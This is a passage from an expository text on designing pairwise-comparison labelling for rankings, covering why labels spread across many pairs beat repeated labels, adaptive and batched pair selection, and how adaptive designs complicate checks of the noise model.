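For the same reason, a ranking usually improves more with labels on new pairs than with extra labels on old ones. Suppose 15,000 labels can be collected for 100 nearly equal items. Collecting 150 on each of 100 pairs that form a ring gives good estimates for those pairs, but the estimated gap between items on opposite sides of the ring has a standard error of 0.82. Spreading the labels over all 4,950 pairs, about three on each, lowers that error to 0.16.

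Three labels on a pair can't show whether the model fits that pair, but the upset check still works on groups of pairs with similar gaps. A sensible compromise is to spread most labels widely and concentrate the rest on a few dozen pairs. These should include both close and far-apart pairs, and they should form loops.

### Choosing pairs adaptively

Labels are more informative if we choose each new pair using the results so far. Li and colleagues estimate how much we should expect a label on each pair to change what we know about the gap between the two items' scores. Pairs with similar scores or very uncertain gaps are the most informative. In their simulations, always choosing the most informative pair worked well until there were about as many labels as pairs. After that, it was better to choose batches of n − 1 pairs that link all n items and are together as informative as possible, especially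 when simulated labellers often reversed their answers. Each batch includes every item, so items continue to be compared even after a few bad labels, and many people can label a batch at once.

In a test on 60 items with 10% of labels reversed, the combined method recovered the scores more accurately than five other methods, except when there were very few labels. An older adaptive method was best at recovering the order alone at first, but the combined method later did about equally well.

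Adaptive designs make the noise model harder to check. They favour close pairs, but slips show up mainly on distant ones, so the data may end up like Jerdee and Newman's sports results, which a model with a shallow slope and one with a floor fit about equally well. Makur and Singh's test also assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier results, so simulations used to set a cut-off should repeat the whole selection procedure. Reserving perhaps a tenth of the labels for pairs drawn at random would provide some distant pairs and a sample on which the ordinary tests are valid.
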